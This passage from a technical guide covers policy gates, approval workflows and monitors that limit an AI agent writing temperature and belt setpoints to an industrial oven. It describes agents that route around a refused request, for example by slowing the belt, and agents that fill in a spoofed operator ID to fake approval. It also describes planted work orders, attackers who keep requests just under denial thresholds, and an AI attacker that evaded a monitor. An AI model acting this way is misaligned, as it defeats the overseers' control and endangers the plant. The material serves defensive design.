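A failure in the middle of a change is worse. Suppose the agent requests 2.1 m/min and 185.0 °C together, so that parts spend less time in a hotter oven. If the gate forwards the speed but fails before forwarding the temperature, parts get 9.5 minutes at 180.0 °C, and some come out underbaked. The process engineer has accepted the scrap from half an hour at a setting like this, but if nobody notices for an eight-hour night, about 1,000 m of belt will pass through the oven at the wrong setting.

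An approved exception can also last too long. A supervisor might allow 188.0 °C for one unusual batch and expect the agent to restore 180.0 °C afterwards. If the gate is down at that point, the agent can't restore the temperature, and the next batch overbakes.

The operator therefore needs an alarm soon after the gate stops and a way to change both setpoints without the gate. This is a reason to put the gate only on the agent's path. If it sits directly in front of the PLC, where all traffic passes, its failure could also cut off the operator's screen. The firewall in front of the PLC carries the same risk, so the plant needs a spare firewall or local controls at the panel.

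Letting writes through when the gate fails would avoid the stuck setpoints, but an outsider could then remove every limit by crashing the gate. For an oven with an operator and an independent trip, refusing writes is the better default. A plant shouldn't rely on an agent to control a process that would become dangerous without the agent's next write.

If the gate sends 1820 (182.0 °C) to the PLC and fails before it replies, the agent has no confirmation that the write succeeded. Repeating a request for 182.0 °C does no harm, but repeating a request to raise the setpoint by two degrees would produce 184.0 °C. The gate should therefore accept only absolute values, and the agent should read the setpoint before trying again. When the gate restarts, it should discard old requests, because a temperature chosen for the 14:00 batch may be wrong an hour later.

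### Commercial gateways

Several companies sell gateways for AI access to plants. The descriptions below are the vendors' own claims.

Trout's *Prepare your industrial network for AI agents* recommends that the AI read only from the historian and send any setpoint change as a proposal to a person or a controlled workflow. Trout says that a restart of its product, Access Gate, stops only new AI and vendor sessions while production continues. For each device, the plant chooses whether a failure blocks traffic or lets it pass. Trout describes rules based on equipment, protocol, read or write access, and time of day. A buyer should ask whether the product can also check the values being written.

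Zentera's *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology* argues for removing network routes before writing policies, because an agent can't use a missing route even if a policy is misconfigured. One of Zentera's products sits in front of PLCs that can't run security software. Another terminates the agent's session, applies rules, and substitutes the real credentials so that the agent never holds them. Zentera sells these controls but still says that an agent that writes setpoints is not a reasonable first deployment.

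### Two Internet-Drafts on agent commands

Two Internet-Drafts from mid-2026 deal with agent commands to industrial equipment. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and are valid for at most six months. Individuals submitted both drafts, and neither is an adopted standard.

Morrison (2026), in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, is mainly concerned with who authorized a command. The draft attaches a signed record to each one, which can bind five things:

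- the agent's identity
- the person or organization it acts for
- that party's consent to the action on that equipment
- a receipt showing that a human decided, where the risk requires it
- an audit record

The requirements depend on the risk. Moving the oven from 180.0 to 182.0 °C would be an "adjust" action, which needs every item except the receipt, though the draft recommends one. Changing the line mode would be a "state-change" and would need all five items. The gate refuses a command if it can't verify a required item, but nothing in the scheme may delay a safety function. The gate must be able to verify the record offline because plants are often cut off from outside networks.

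Morrison points out that an attacker can stop legitimate commands by making valid records impossible to check. A compromised agent can also do anything its consent covers. The draft does not specify the message format and reports no interoperable implementations.

*A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026) focuses more on whether the command that reaches the equipment is exactly the one that was authorized. The system computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the device, tag, value, unit, operating mode, zone and interlock flags. It then issues a single-use permission tied to that digest, the current version of the policy and the component that will perform the write. Just before writing, that component recomputes the digest and checks that it matches the original. A permission for 182.0 °C at one oven therefore can't authorize 185.0 °C there, or 182.0 °C at another oven. In the draft's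 example, the permission lasts five seconds.

Das places the final check in the last software component that can refuse a write before an output changes. With Modbus, this is the gateway that creates the write message, and the plant must close or list every other route to the same registers. The draft estimates that the check typically takes well under 1 to 5 ms, but reports no measurements. It also says related concepts appear in an international patent filing, which a company should look into before building a product on this design.

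The record in Morrison's draft can show that the engineer agreed to let the agent adjust the oven, while the digest in Das's draft would catch a value that changed after approval. Neither can show whether 182.0 °C was a sensible choice.

A single gate that checks a request and writes it immediately has little need for these mechanisms, because nothing else can alter the request in between. The digest is useful when one component decides on a request and another writes it, or when a person approves a change several minutes before it takes effect. A plant can store the fields from both drafts in its own approval records without adopting either format.

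## Writing the rules for a write request

Before a policy engine can apply the plant's limits, someone has to write them as exact rules. The oven's process engineer starts in plain words:

- The temperature setpoint stays between 175 and 185 °C.
- One write moves it by at most 2 °C, and at least 10 minutes pass between the agent's writes.
- A setpoint more than 4 °C from the recipe's 180 °C needs approval.
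- The agent may write only while the line runs in automatic mode and the temperature reading is valid.
- Belt speed stays between 1.8 and 2.2 m/min.

These rules revise the limits the engineer chose when deciding the agent's authority. With approval, the agent could previously set the oven as low as 170 °C or as high as 190 °C, but now it can't go outside 175 to 185 °C even with approval. The allowed belt speed range is slightly wider than the earlier 1.9 to 2.1 m/min, because test parts cured well at both new limits with the oven at 180 °C.

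### How Open Policy Agent reaches a decision

Toyoda and colleagues name Rego, Cedar and CEL as languages people use to write rules for agent gateways. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine. The gate sends OPA the facts about a request as structured text, called the input, and queries the value of one rule. OPA returns that value, and the gate acts on it.

Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains how rules combine. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold. If several rules share a name, only one needs to apply. If none applies, the result is undefined rather than false. A comparison with a missing value is also undefined, even a "not equal" comparison.

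Missing data can let a write through. Under the rule "permit if the temperature is at most 185 °C", OPA doesn't permit a write if the input contains no temperature, because the rule doesn't apply. If the engineer instead writes "refuse if the temperature is above 185 °C" and permits whatever no rule refuses, a write without a temperature goes through, because the refusal doesn't apply. Listing the conditions for permission is therefore safer.

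Default deny takes one line in Rego, `default allow := false`. In an example from Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples*, this line makes the result false even though the request lacks the fields the rules expect. Without it, the gate would get no result and would need its own way to handle that.

OPA has no built-in priority for prohibitions, so an engineer who wants a prohibition to override a permission has to write it into the permission, for example "permit if the checks pass and not maintenance". But `not` succeeds when the value it negates is undefined. If the gate fails to send the maintenance flag, OPA permits the write even while someone is working on the oven. The condition `input.maintenance == false` avoids this because it holds only if the gate has sent `false`.

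A function that fails, perhaps because it received text instead of a number, also returns undefined by default. Open Policy Agent has a strict setting that stops the evaluation with an error instead. The gate should refuse the write in both cases.

### How Cedar differs

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developed specifically for authorization. Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids. Cedar denies a request that no policy permits, and a single matching `forbid` outweighs any number of matching permits. An engineer could write part of the oven's rules like this:

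```cedar
permit (principal == Agent::"oven-trimmer-1",
        action == Action::"write",
        resource == Tag::"oven1.temperature_setpoint")
when { context.value >= 1750 && context.value <= 1850 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"write", resource)
when { context.mode != "automatic" };
```

The `forbid` applies to every agent and every tag, including tags that engineers add later. This suits conditions that no exception should override.

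Missing data can also keep a `forbid` from applying. Cedar skips a policy that tries to read a missing field, so in this example the prohibition would not apply to a request without a mode. Cedar can catch many such mistakes before the rules go into use by checking policies against a schema, which lists the fields that each request must contain.

Cedar returns only allow or deny. To add "ask for approval" as a third answer, the gate could query Cedar twice, once for a write by the agent alone and once for a write with approval. AWS says that Cedar is designed so that automated reasoning can analyze its policies. An engineer could then check whether the policies ever allow a request above 185 °C, instead of testing only a few temperatures.

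### Where the facts come from

Neither engine tracks the oven's state in real time. Cedar decides from the data the gate supplies. OPA can hold copies of outside data, but Open Policy Agent's *External Data* warns that OPA isn't designed to be the authoritative source for that data. The page describes five ways to supply data, which differ in how out of date the data can be.

| How the data reaches OPA | How old the data can be | Possible use at the oven |
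|---|---|---|
| In a signed login token | As old as the token | The agent's identity and task |
| In the input | As old as the gate's latest reading | Setpoints, line mode, sensor status |
| In a bundle that OPA downloads with its rules | The delays in copying and downloading, added together | Ranges for each coating |
| Pushed by another program | The delays in collecting and pushing, added together | The recipe for the current batch |
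| Fetched during the decision | No delay | The production schedule |

In the bundle example from Open Policy Agent (OPA), a server copies the data every five minutes and OPA downloads the bundle every two minutes, so the data can be seven minutes old. That delay is acceptable for a coating's temperature range. But if OPA got the line mode the same way, the AI agent could still change the belt speed for up to seven minutes after an operator switched the line to manual to clear a jam.

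Fetching data during the decision avoids the delay, but OPA may return no decision if the other system is slow or down, and its built-in functions for fetching data don't retry. The oven's rules need few facts, so the gate can read them all from the PLC and the recipe system and put them in the input. But the gate and the rules then depend on each other. If the engineer adds a rule about alarms, a programmer has to change the gate to send alarm data too. Until then, a rule that requires that data will refuse every write.

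### The oven's policy in Rego

For a request to move the oven from 180.0 to 182.0 °C, the gate builds this input:

```json
{"agent": "oven-trimmer-1",
 "tag": "temp",
 "before": {"temp": 1800, "belt": 200},
 "after":  {"temp": 1820, "belt": 200},
 "recipe_temp": 1800,
 "mode": "automatic",
 "sensor_ok": true,
 "minutes_since_write": 34}
```

Temperatures are in tenths of a degree and belt speeds in hundredths of a metre per minute so that both are whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors at the limits. The agent supplies only the tag and the new value. The gate reads both current setpoints from the PLC and works out what they would be after the write.

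```rego
package oven

default decision := "refuse"

decision := "permit" if {
    checks_pass
    recipe_gap <= 40
}

decision := "ask" if {
    checks_pass
    recipe_gap > 40
}

recipe_gap := abs(input.after.temp - input.recipe_temp)

checks_pass if {
    input.agent == "oven-trimmer-1"
    input.tag in {"temp", "belt"}
    input.mode == "automatic"
    input.sensor_ok == true
    input.after.temp >= 1750
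    input.after.temp <= 1850
    abs(input.after.temp - input.before.temp) <= 20
    input.minutes_since_write >= 10
    input.after.belt >= 180
    input.after.belt <= 220
    enough_heat
}

enough_heat if input.after.temp >= 1780
enough_heat if 2000 / input.after.belt >= 9.5
```

Line by line:

- `package oven` gives the rules a name under which the gate can ask for them.
- `default decision := "refuse"` is the default deny. It also covers any request with missing data.
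- The "permit" rule applies if all the checks pass and the new temperature is within 4.0 °C of the recipe.
- The "ask" rule applies if the same checks pass but the temperature is further away. It uses `> 40` instead of `not recipe_gap <= 40`, because the version with `not` would ask for approval when the recipe value was missing.
- `recipe_gap` is the distance from the recipe. The function `abs` drops the minus sign, so 176 and 184 °C are equally far from 180 °C.
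- The `agent` line admits one agent and nobody else.
- The `tag` line limits it to two tags. Without this line, a request to start the burner could pass every other check, since it would leave both setpoints where they were.
- The `mode` and `sensor_ok` lines require automatic mode and a valid temperature reading.
- The next two lines set the range, from 175.0 to 185.0 °C.
- The second use of `abs` limits the step to 2.0 °C in either direction.
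- The `minutes_since_write` line enforces the wait. It counts writes to both tags, so the agent can't change the temperature and then the belt a minute later.
- The two `belt` lines keep the speed between 1.8 and 2.2 m/min.
- `enough_heat` is a rule that the engineer adds after looking at the two setpoints together. It passes if the oven is at 178.0 °C or hotter, or if each part spends at least 9.5 minutes inside. The number 2000 is the oven's 20 m length in hundredths of a metre.

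The wait depends on the gate's own record of past writes. If the gate restarts and loses that record, the value is missing and OPA refuses every write request. The gate should therefore store the time of the last write on disk. Before the first write, it can count from when it started.

The gate must also send that value as a number. Rego compares values of different types without raising an error, and it ranks any text above any number. If the gate sent "never" before the agent's first write, Rego would treat that as greater than 10, and the wait would not be enforced. The gate can avoid this by checking the type of every field before it calls OPA.

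### Seven requests

The recipe temperature is 180 °C in every case below. The belt runs at 2.0 m/min unless the table gives another speed, and the agent always waits ten minutes between writes.

| Request | Starting point | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182.0 °C | 180.0 °C | Permit | 2 °C from the recipe |
| 184.0 °C | 182.0 °C | Permit | 4 °C from the recipe, exactly on the limit |
| 185.0 °C | 184.0 °C | Ask | 5 °C from the recipe |
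| 356 °C | 180.0 °C | Refuse | Above 185 °C |
| Raw value 180 | 180.0 °C | Refuse | Means 18.0 °C |
| Belt at 2.2 m/min | 176.0 °C | Refuse | 9.1 minutes in a cool oven |
| 177.0 °C | 178.0 °C, belt at 2.2 m/min | Refuse | 9.1 minutes in a cool oven |

The steps of +2, +2 and +1 °C all pass the range and step rules, but together they move the oven 5 °C away from its recipe temperature. A rule that limits only the size of each step allows any total change if the agent makes enough writes. The recipe rule limits the total change relative to a value that the agent can't change.

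An agent that reads a data sheet in Fahrenheit might ask for 356, the equivalent of 180 °C, and the tool server would convert this to the raw value 3560. The value would be too low if the tool server failed to multiply by ten and sent 180 instead of 1800. Both 3560 and 180 fit in an unsigned 16-bit register, so the data-type checks in the IndustriConnect servers would accept them. The engineering range rejects both, and would also stop the agent from sending the second oven's 165.0 °C to the first.

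The belt request is harder to catch because 176 °C and 2.2 m/min are each within limits. Parts would travel the 20 m in 9.1 minutes, in an oven that is already cooler than usual. The last request creates the same kind of combination by lowering the temperature while the belt is already fast. The policy would have allowed that request if the engineer had attached the rule only to belt writes. The policy therefore checks the setpoints as they would be after the write, whichever of them is changing.

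The right answers to the temperature requests in the table are permit, ask and refuse. A permission for the whole temperature tool would give them all the same answer, so it is too coarse to control the oven.

The step rule slows the agent if a planted work order asks for 184 °C, but the agent can still reach that temperature from 180 °C with two writes ten minutes apart, neither of which needs approval.

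### Rules that need a record of past writes

Most of the oven's rules need only current values. The step rule needs no history because the PLC already holds the previous setpoint. The recipe rule limits total drift without counting writes. Rules like these are the easiest to maintain because a restart can't erase the facts they use.

The ten-minute wait does need a record. Manditereza suggests that a broker allow at most two setpoint writes a minute for an oven. That would stop a runaway program, but the agent could still raise the plant's oven setpoint from 180 to 184 °C in half a minute, long before the effect of the first step was visible. A ten-minute wait lets one full load of parts pass through before the agent's next change.

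Even so, the agent could alternate between 180 and 182 °C all night, and all of its writes, up to 48 in an eight-hour shift, would pass. To prevent this, Manditereza also proposes a limit on the number of changes per shift, giving 20 as an example for heating and ventilation. A limit of 16 would be enough for the oven, since the agent doesn't need more in a shift. The gate would count the writes and include the total in the input, and the engineer would add one line: `input.writes_this_shift < 16`.

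Some newer engines keep the history themselves. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that Dogwood supports rate limits, required orders of tool calls and limits on cumulative effects. But an operator who changes the oven's setpoint at the panel makes no tool call, so the gate still has to read the current value from the PLC.

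### Agent Control Protocol

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, argues that an engine that evaluates each request in isolation can't stop harmful sequences of valid requests, however well someone tunes its thresholds. His draft specification gives each request a risk score that combines fixed factors with signals from a record of past behaviour, such as how often the agent has repeated an action. An agent that misbehaves can also enter a cooldown. The protocol then admits, denies or escalates the request.

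Fernandez tested the idea with 500 valid financial transfer requests that all had the same base score. A version without memory approved all 500. The full protocol let only two run without further review. It began escalating after three actions and denying after eleven.

The large difference is partly a result of how the comparison was set up, since the version without memory couldn't distinguish request 1 from request 500. OPA doesn't keep a record of past requests either, but the oven's policy still enforces a ten-minute wait because the gate supplies the elapsed time. Fernandez's design is similarly split into a decision function without memory and a ledger that stores the history. He says OPA could serve as the policy engine in his protocol. The oven's plant can therefore add memory without adopting a new policy language, as long as it has a reliable record that the agent can't alter.

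His other experiments show how easily a count can include the wrong actions. An earlier version counted all of an agent's actions together, so frequent harmless actions in one place could lead to denials elsewhere. The current version counts separately for each combination of agent, permission and resource. At the oven, separate counts would keep routine belt changes from counting toward the limit on temperature changes. But they would also let the agent make twice as many changes by alternating between the two tags, so the oven's wait covers both.

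Counting by agent also lets the total number of writes to one resource grow with the number of agents. When several agents acted on one resource, each got two approvals. At that rate, ten agents could make 20 approved changes to one oven while each stayed within its own limit. The total affects the parts, so the plant should count writes per oven.

Fernandez also found that an adversary who knows the formula can keep every request within the rules, so the protocol never denies one. An agent that writes to the oven every ten minutes, always within 4 °C of the recipe, would likewise never be denied. The rules would still limit the harm, but no denial would alert anyone. The protocol includes a monitor for falls in the denial rate, which detected the change three batches before denials stopped completely. The work is a single author's draft, and the transfer test used requests much simpler than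 those in a process where temperature and speed interact.

### Tether and labels that follow data

The planted work order is a different problem because the gate has no record of what the agent read. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine for coding agents that keeps such a record by attaching security labels to data.

In their example, an agent may upload a harmless report to an outside website, but a company inventory must stay private. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and then runs exactly the same upload command again. Tether allows the upload before the copy and denies it afterwards, because the "sensitive" label has moved from the inventory to the report. For each command, it works as follows:

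1. It runs the command in a temporary layer over the computer's files and holds back outgoing network requests.
2. It records what the command asks the operating system to do, and translates this into a short list of actions such as read, copy and upload.
3. It checks each action against the rules and the current labels.
4. If the rules permit everything, it makes the changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

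A matching denial always overrides a permission, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. One policy can also require another, so a plant-wide policy could set limits that no rule for an individual oven can loosen. Sistla and colleagues proved these properties with Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematical proofs.

They then replayed recorded runs from two sets of software tasks. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs that were within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model judges each command. It caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. When they gave Auto Mode Tether's rules as text, its false alarms fell to 3.5%, but the share of harmful runs it caught also fell, to 89.2%.

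The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether can trace every action, which rules out those with background processes or database queries. Sistla and colleagues judge that 28.2% of runs in one set and 22.1% in the other require an understanding of content that no formal monitor has. They also refined their policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so it might do worse on new tasks. In a separate test, an AI attacker got past an early version in 40% of its attempts. After the developers fixed the gaps it found, none of its attempts got past the final version.

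Temporary execution can't work at the oven, because the plant can't heat a batch of parts and then discard the result. Labels could work if the read server marked work orders as untrusted and notified the gate whenever the agent read one. The gate would then require approval for every later temperature change in that task. A person would have to approve the planted 184 °C, even though each step toward it is within the limits.

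This would lead to many unnecessary approvals. Tether treats anything an agent reads as something that may influence whatever it does next, and 17 of its 74 false alarms came from commands that had only opened secret files while searching a folder. The oven's agent reads work orders every night, so nearly all its writes could need approval. The plant could reduce the number of approvals by letting the agent read scrap counts and temperatures freely, but work orders only when those figures don't explain a problem.

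Tether doesn't yet count actions or limit their rate, which Sistla and colleagues suggest as future work. Dogwood looks back over a time window, but they say it keeps no lasting labels on data. A plant that wants both a shift budget and lasting labels would have to combine tools or keep some of the records in its own gate.

### Ranges that go out of date

Suppose the plant introduces a coating that cures at 165 °C. The oven's policy rejects every temperature near that, so the agent can't set the oven for the new product. This is safe but inconvenient, and someone may widen the range to 160–185 °C to get the agent running again. The wider range then applies to the old coating too. The recipe and step rules would still limit what the agent can write, but the range check would no longer catch a temperature meant for the other coating.

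A better policy looks up the range for the coating in use. In an example from Open Policy Agent, a general limit applies unless a table contains a specific one. Most roles can spend up to 1,000, but staff can spend up to 10,000. For the oven, the engineer should leave out the general limit so that the policy refuses the request if the coating isn't in the table.

A limit can also become wrong when someone changes the equipment. If an engineer rescales the temperature tag from tenths to hundredths of a degree, 180 °C becomes 18000 in the PLC. A request for 1820 would still pass the range rule, but it would now mean 18.2 °C. The step rule would happen to catch it because 1820 is far from 18000, but the plant shouldn't rely on that. Every limit needs an owner, a reason and a review date, and changes to recipes, sensors or tag scales should also trigger a review.

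### Gaps between rules

The oven's policy has a rule for a cool oven with a fast belt but none for a hot oven with a slow one. It therefore permits 184 °C at 1.8 m/min, which keeps each part in the oven for 11.1 minutes. The engineer could add a maximum time for temperatures above 182 °C. To find such gaps, the engineer can draw both ranges as a rectangle, with temperature along one side and belt speed along the other, and consider what would happen to the parts at each corner.

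The policy can also leave the oven stuck at a bad setting. An operator might set 188 °C by hand for one unusual batch and expect the agent to return the oven to the recipe temperature afterwards. The step rule lets the agent go no lower than 186 °C in one write, but the range rule rejects 186 °C. The agent can't change the belt either, because the policy checks the temperature at every write. The engineer could add a rule that permits steps towards the recipe from outside the range. Until then, the gate should notify the operator that only a person can restore the temperature.

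### Rules that conflict or widen each other

In Open Policy Agent (OPA), a Rego rule that returns a single value can't return two different values for the same request. If one rule sets the maximum step to 2 °C and another sets it to 1 °C for night shifts, OPA returns an error whenever both apply. OPA finds some conflicts when it loads the rules, but others appear only when a particular request comes in. This one might first appear at night, and the agent then couldn't write until someone fixed the rules. In Cedar, `forbid` overrides `permit` without an error, so the only sign of a conflict may be that the agent makes fewer changes than the engineer expected.

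An engineer who means to tighten the Rego policy can also loosen it by accident. Suppose they add this for the night shift:

```rego
checks_pass if {
    input.night == true
    abs(input.after.temp - input.before.temp) <= 10
}
```

This rule weakens the policy at night, although it looks like a stricter step limit. Rules with the same name are alternatives, so a request that satisfies this shorter rule passes even if it fails the longer one. The policy would no longer check the agent, the tag, the line mode or the belt speed. Even a burner start would pass at 180 °C, because it leaves the temperature setpoint unchanged, and only the gate's table of registers would still stop it. The engineer should have put the new limit inside the existing rule. Tether avoids this problem because adding a permissive rule can't undo an existing denial.

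### Rules drafted by a language model

AWS offers a way to generate Dogwood policies from descriptions in ordinary language. This could help a process engineer who doesn't program, but the result can look right and still be wrong. From "never change the temperature by more than 2 °C at a time", a model might write:

```rego
input.after.temp - input.before.temp <= 20
```

This rule limits increases but not decreases. A drop from 184 to 176 °C gives −80, which is less than 20, and both temperatures are within 4 °C of the recipe, so the policy would permit the 8 °C drop in one write. A reviewer who tested only increases would miss the error.

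Open Policy Agent's documentation warns of another common mistake that a model could easily make. Suppose the agent must not write during a burner fault, and the rule looks for an alarm whose name isn't "burner fault". If the active alarms are "burner fault" and "door open", the rule finds "door open" and passes. The rule needs the keyword `every` to check all the alarms. But `every` also succeeds on an empty list, so the gate must not send an empty list when it fails to read the alarms.

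Sistla and colleagues used a language model to draft their own policy, which grew to 24 rules. They tested each draft against recorded runs and checked that seven required properties held for any sequence of actions. A model also wrote the proofs, and Lean verified them. For the oven, one such property might be that no series of unapproved writes can take the setpoint more than 4 °C from the current recipe, provided the recipe doesn't change.

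A proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove. That property leaves out the belt, so a policy could satisfy it and still underbake every part. The process engineer should therefore review the rules before anyone loads them into the gate. The review should cover the code, a plain-language version of the rules, and worked examples of requests on both sides of every limit. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years to develop. The oven has far fewer rules, but its engineer should still expect to revise them several times.

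## When a person must approve

When the oven's policy returns "ask", as it does for 185.0 °C, the gate holds the request until a person answers. For agents in general, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules that refuse first, then the rules that permit, and sending a person only the requests that remain.

The remaining requests should be those where a person may know something the rules don't cover. An operator might know that tonight's parts are thicker than usual, which would be a good reason to approve 185.0 °C. If the operator has only the same numbers the policy engine uses, the engineer should write a rule instead of requiring approval.

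An engineer who writes "ask" whenever the right rule is unclear leaves the decision to whoever is on shift when the agent requests approval, even at 3 a.m. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds set standing rules for an agent's everyday tasks and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent later tried to go beyond its task, 148 such actions went through, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

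### What the approver needs to see

A prompt that says "write 1850 to register 100?" is nearly useless to an operator. A better one for the same request might look like this:

| On the screen | For this request |
|---|---|
| Item | Oven 1, temperature setpoint |
| Change | From 184.0 to 185.0 °C (recipe: 180.0 °C) |
| Recent changes | 180.0 to 182.0 °C at 01:40, then to 184.0 °C at 01:55 |
| Agent's reason, not checked | Underbaked parts in batch 4471 |
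| Present state | Automatic, measured 184.1 °C, belt at 2.0 m/min, no alarms |
| Expected effect | A hotter oven within minutes, and more risk of overbaking |
| To undo | Set 184.0 °C at the panel; overbaked parts stay overbaked |
| Answer by | 02:20 |

The gate fills in every line of the approval screen except the agent's reason, using its own readings and text the process engineer wrote in advance. The agent's reason could come from a planted work order, so the screen labels it as unchecked.

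The recent changes matter because one more degree looks harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in office work. In one example, an agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that it has filled with data the user wanted to keep private. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

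| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one sentence | 24.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but each screen had only 20 users, and the data are also consistent with no difference. People approved slightly fewer safe requests with the last screen (85.8%) than with the first (91.7%).

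Even a good approval screen can't reveal that a temperature sensor is drifting, because the operator sees the same wrong reading as the agent. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors. At the oven, the operator could use a handheld thermometer.

### Binding an approval to one write

Suppose the agent requests an oven setpoint of 185.0 °C at 02:10. At 02:12 an operator finds overbaked parts and turns the oven down to 180.0 °C at the panel. At 02:13 the shift supervisor, who hasn't heard about the change, approves the agent's request on a tablet. If the gate writes the approved value, it raises the setpoint by 5 °C and undoes the operator's correction.

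An approval should cover one tag, one old value and one new value, and it should work only once. The gate can store a digest of these fields, as in Das's draft, and compare it with the current values just before writing. If the old value no longer matches, the gate discards the approval. Hossain and colleagues' system similarly checks a request again if its details change after the review.

The approval should also lapse if the process changes, but the plant has to decide which changes count. The measured temperature moves by a tenth of a degree all the time, so an approval tied to the exact reading would almost never survive. For the oven, the engineer could cancel an approval in any of these cases:

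- Either setpoint, the line mode, the recipe or the batch changes.
- A new alarm appears.
- The measured temperature moves by more than 1 °C.

If no one answers the request within ten minutes, the gate refuses it, because the scrap figures behind it are getting old. Once someone approves, the gate should repeat its checks and write within a few seconds.

After a person refuses a request, an agent may try to get the same result another way. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, had refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. At the oven, an agent whose request for 185.0 °C is refused could slow the belt from 2.0 to 1.8 m/min, which also gives the parts more heat. The policy permits this without approval. After a refusal, the gate should therefore send the person who refused any other request that adds heat to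 the same batch.

### When the agent supplies the approver's name

Glama's *industrial-mcp* documents a free tool server that can start and stop motors at grain stores. By default its write tool performs a dry run, which reports what would happen without doing it. For a real start, the agent might send this:

```json
{"name": "trigger_motor_action",
 "arguments": {"motor_id": "fan-7-1",
               "action": "start",
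               "dry_run": false,
               "operator_id": "op-42",
               "reason": "Silo 7 is at 32.1 °C"}}
```

The model wrote the whole message that appears to show operator 42 approving the start. It could have found the operator's identifier in an old log or made it up, so operator 42 may not even know about the request.

| The server's check | What it establishes | What it doesn't establish |
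|---|---|---|
| `dry_run` is false | The call requests a real action | That a person wanted it |
| The call has an operator identifier and a reason | The agent supplied both | That the operator saw the request or agreed |
| The safety conditions hold | The motor and plant passed the coded tests | That starting the fan is a good idea |
| Someone started the server with writes enabled | The plant allows writes in general | That anyone approved this write |

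The developer acknowledges that the operator field "can be spoofed by a clever prompt" and writes that the server's write setting matters most. He tested the checks on a physical output pin with an LED attached. A call without an operator identifier left the pin off, and a complete call turned it on. He doesn't describe a test with a false identifier.

The design omits a confirmation step because it would delay and interrupt the agent's work. A dry run replaces that step, but the result goes back to the model, so no person has to look at it.

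The identifier can also make the records misleading. The server's log would list op-42 as having started the fan, whereas CISA and its partners want logs to identify the AI separately from any user. The server also doesn't log dry runs, so investigators couldn't see what the agent had tried first. A plant should ask how the approver's name gets into the record before it relies on any tool server that lists one.

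### A separate channel for approval

A real approval has to come from somewhere the agent can't write. For the oven, it could work like this:

1. The gate receives the request for 185.0 °C, gets "ask" from the policy engine, and stores the request under a number.
2. The gate sends the details directly to an approval page on the operator's screen. They don't pass through the agent.
3. The operator logs in with a badge and a PIN, reads the page, and approves or refuses.
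4. The approval service signs the answer, together with the operator's identity, the time and the digest of the request.
5. The gate verifies the signature, repeats its checks and writes 1850 once.
6. The log records the agent as the requester and the operator as the approver.

The agent receives only the result. If it sends an `operator_id` anyway, the gate ignores it.

The approval channel fails if the agent can use it. For example, an agent that controls a browser on the operator's computer could press the approve button in a session the operator left open. The approval page should therefore run on a device the agent can't reach and require the PIN for every approval. If the whole shift shares one login, the signature shows only that someone on the shift approved the action.

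### Twelve lines and one operator

Suppose one operator is responsible for twelve lines, and the agent on each line requests approval every ten minutes. The operator would receive 72 requests an hour, or 576 in an eight-hour shift. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 9.6 hours, so the operator would fall behind even without doing anything else.

If rules decide 90% of the requests, about 58 remain for a person to review, which takes about 58 minutes. The plant can also limit how often each agent requests approval. Sixteen requests per line per shift would be enough at the oven.

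| Arrangement | Approvals per shift | Operator's time | Average per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every request | 576 | 9.6 hours | 12 |
| Rules settle 90% | About 58 | 58 minutes | 1.2 |
| Rules settle 90%, with 16 requests per line | About 19 | 19 minutes | 0.4 |

There seems to be no published limit for such approvals, but there are limits for alarms, which also interrupt an operator and call for a decision. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, a chemical engineering body, draws on the main alarm standards and sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console. About two in ten minutes is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs around ten minutes to assess an alarm, act, and see the process respond.

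By that measure, 58 approvals in a shift would slightly exceed the target even with no alarms. The full 576 would average 12 every ten minutes. The guidance gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. According to the automation supplier Emerson, the same standards set the long-term maximum an operator can handle at 12 alarms an hour, or 96 in a shift. Under that looser limit, 58 approvals would leave room for 38 alarms.

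Many operators may already have too many alarms to take on approval requests as well. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares a recommended 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. These figures are old, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries and smaller plants to adjust its targets, so a plant should count its own alarms before adding approvals.

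The comparison is rough because an approval can take less time than handling an alarm. The one-minute estimate covers reading the page and deciding, but not walking to the oven or checking the parts later.

Averages also hide peaks in approval requests. If all twelve lines change product at 06:00 and their agents ask for approval at the same time, the last answer comes twelve minutes later. By then, two of the requests have expired.

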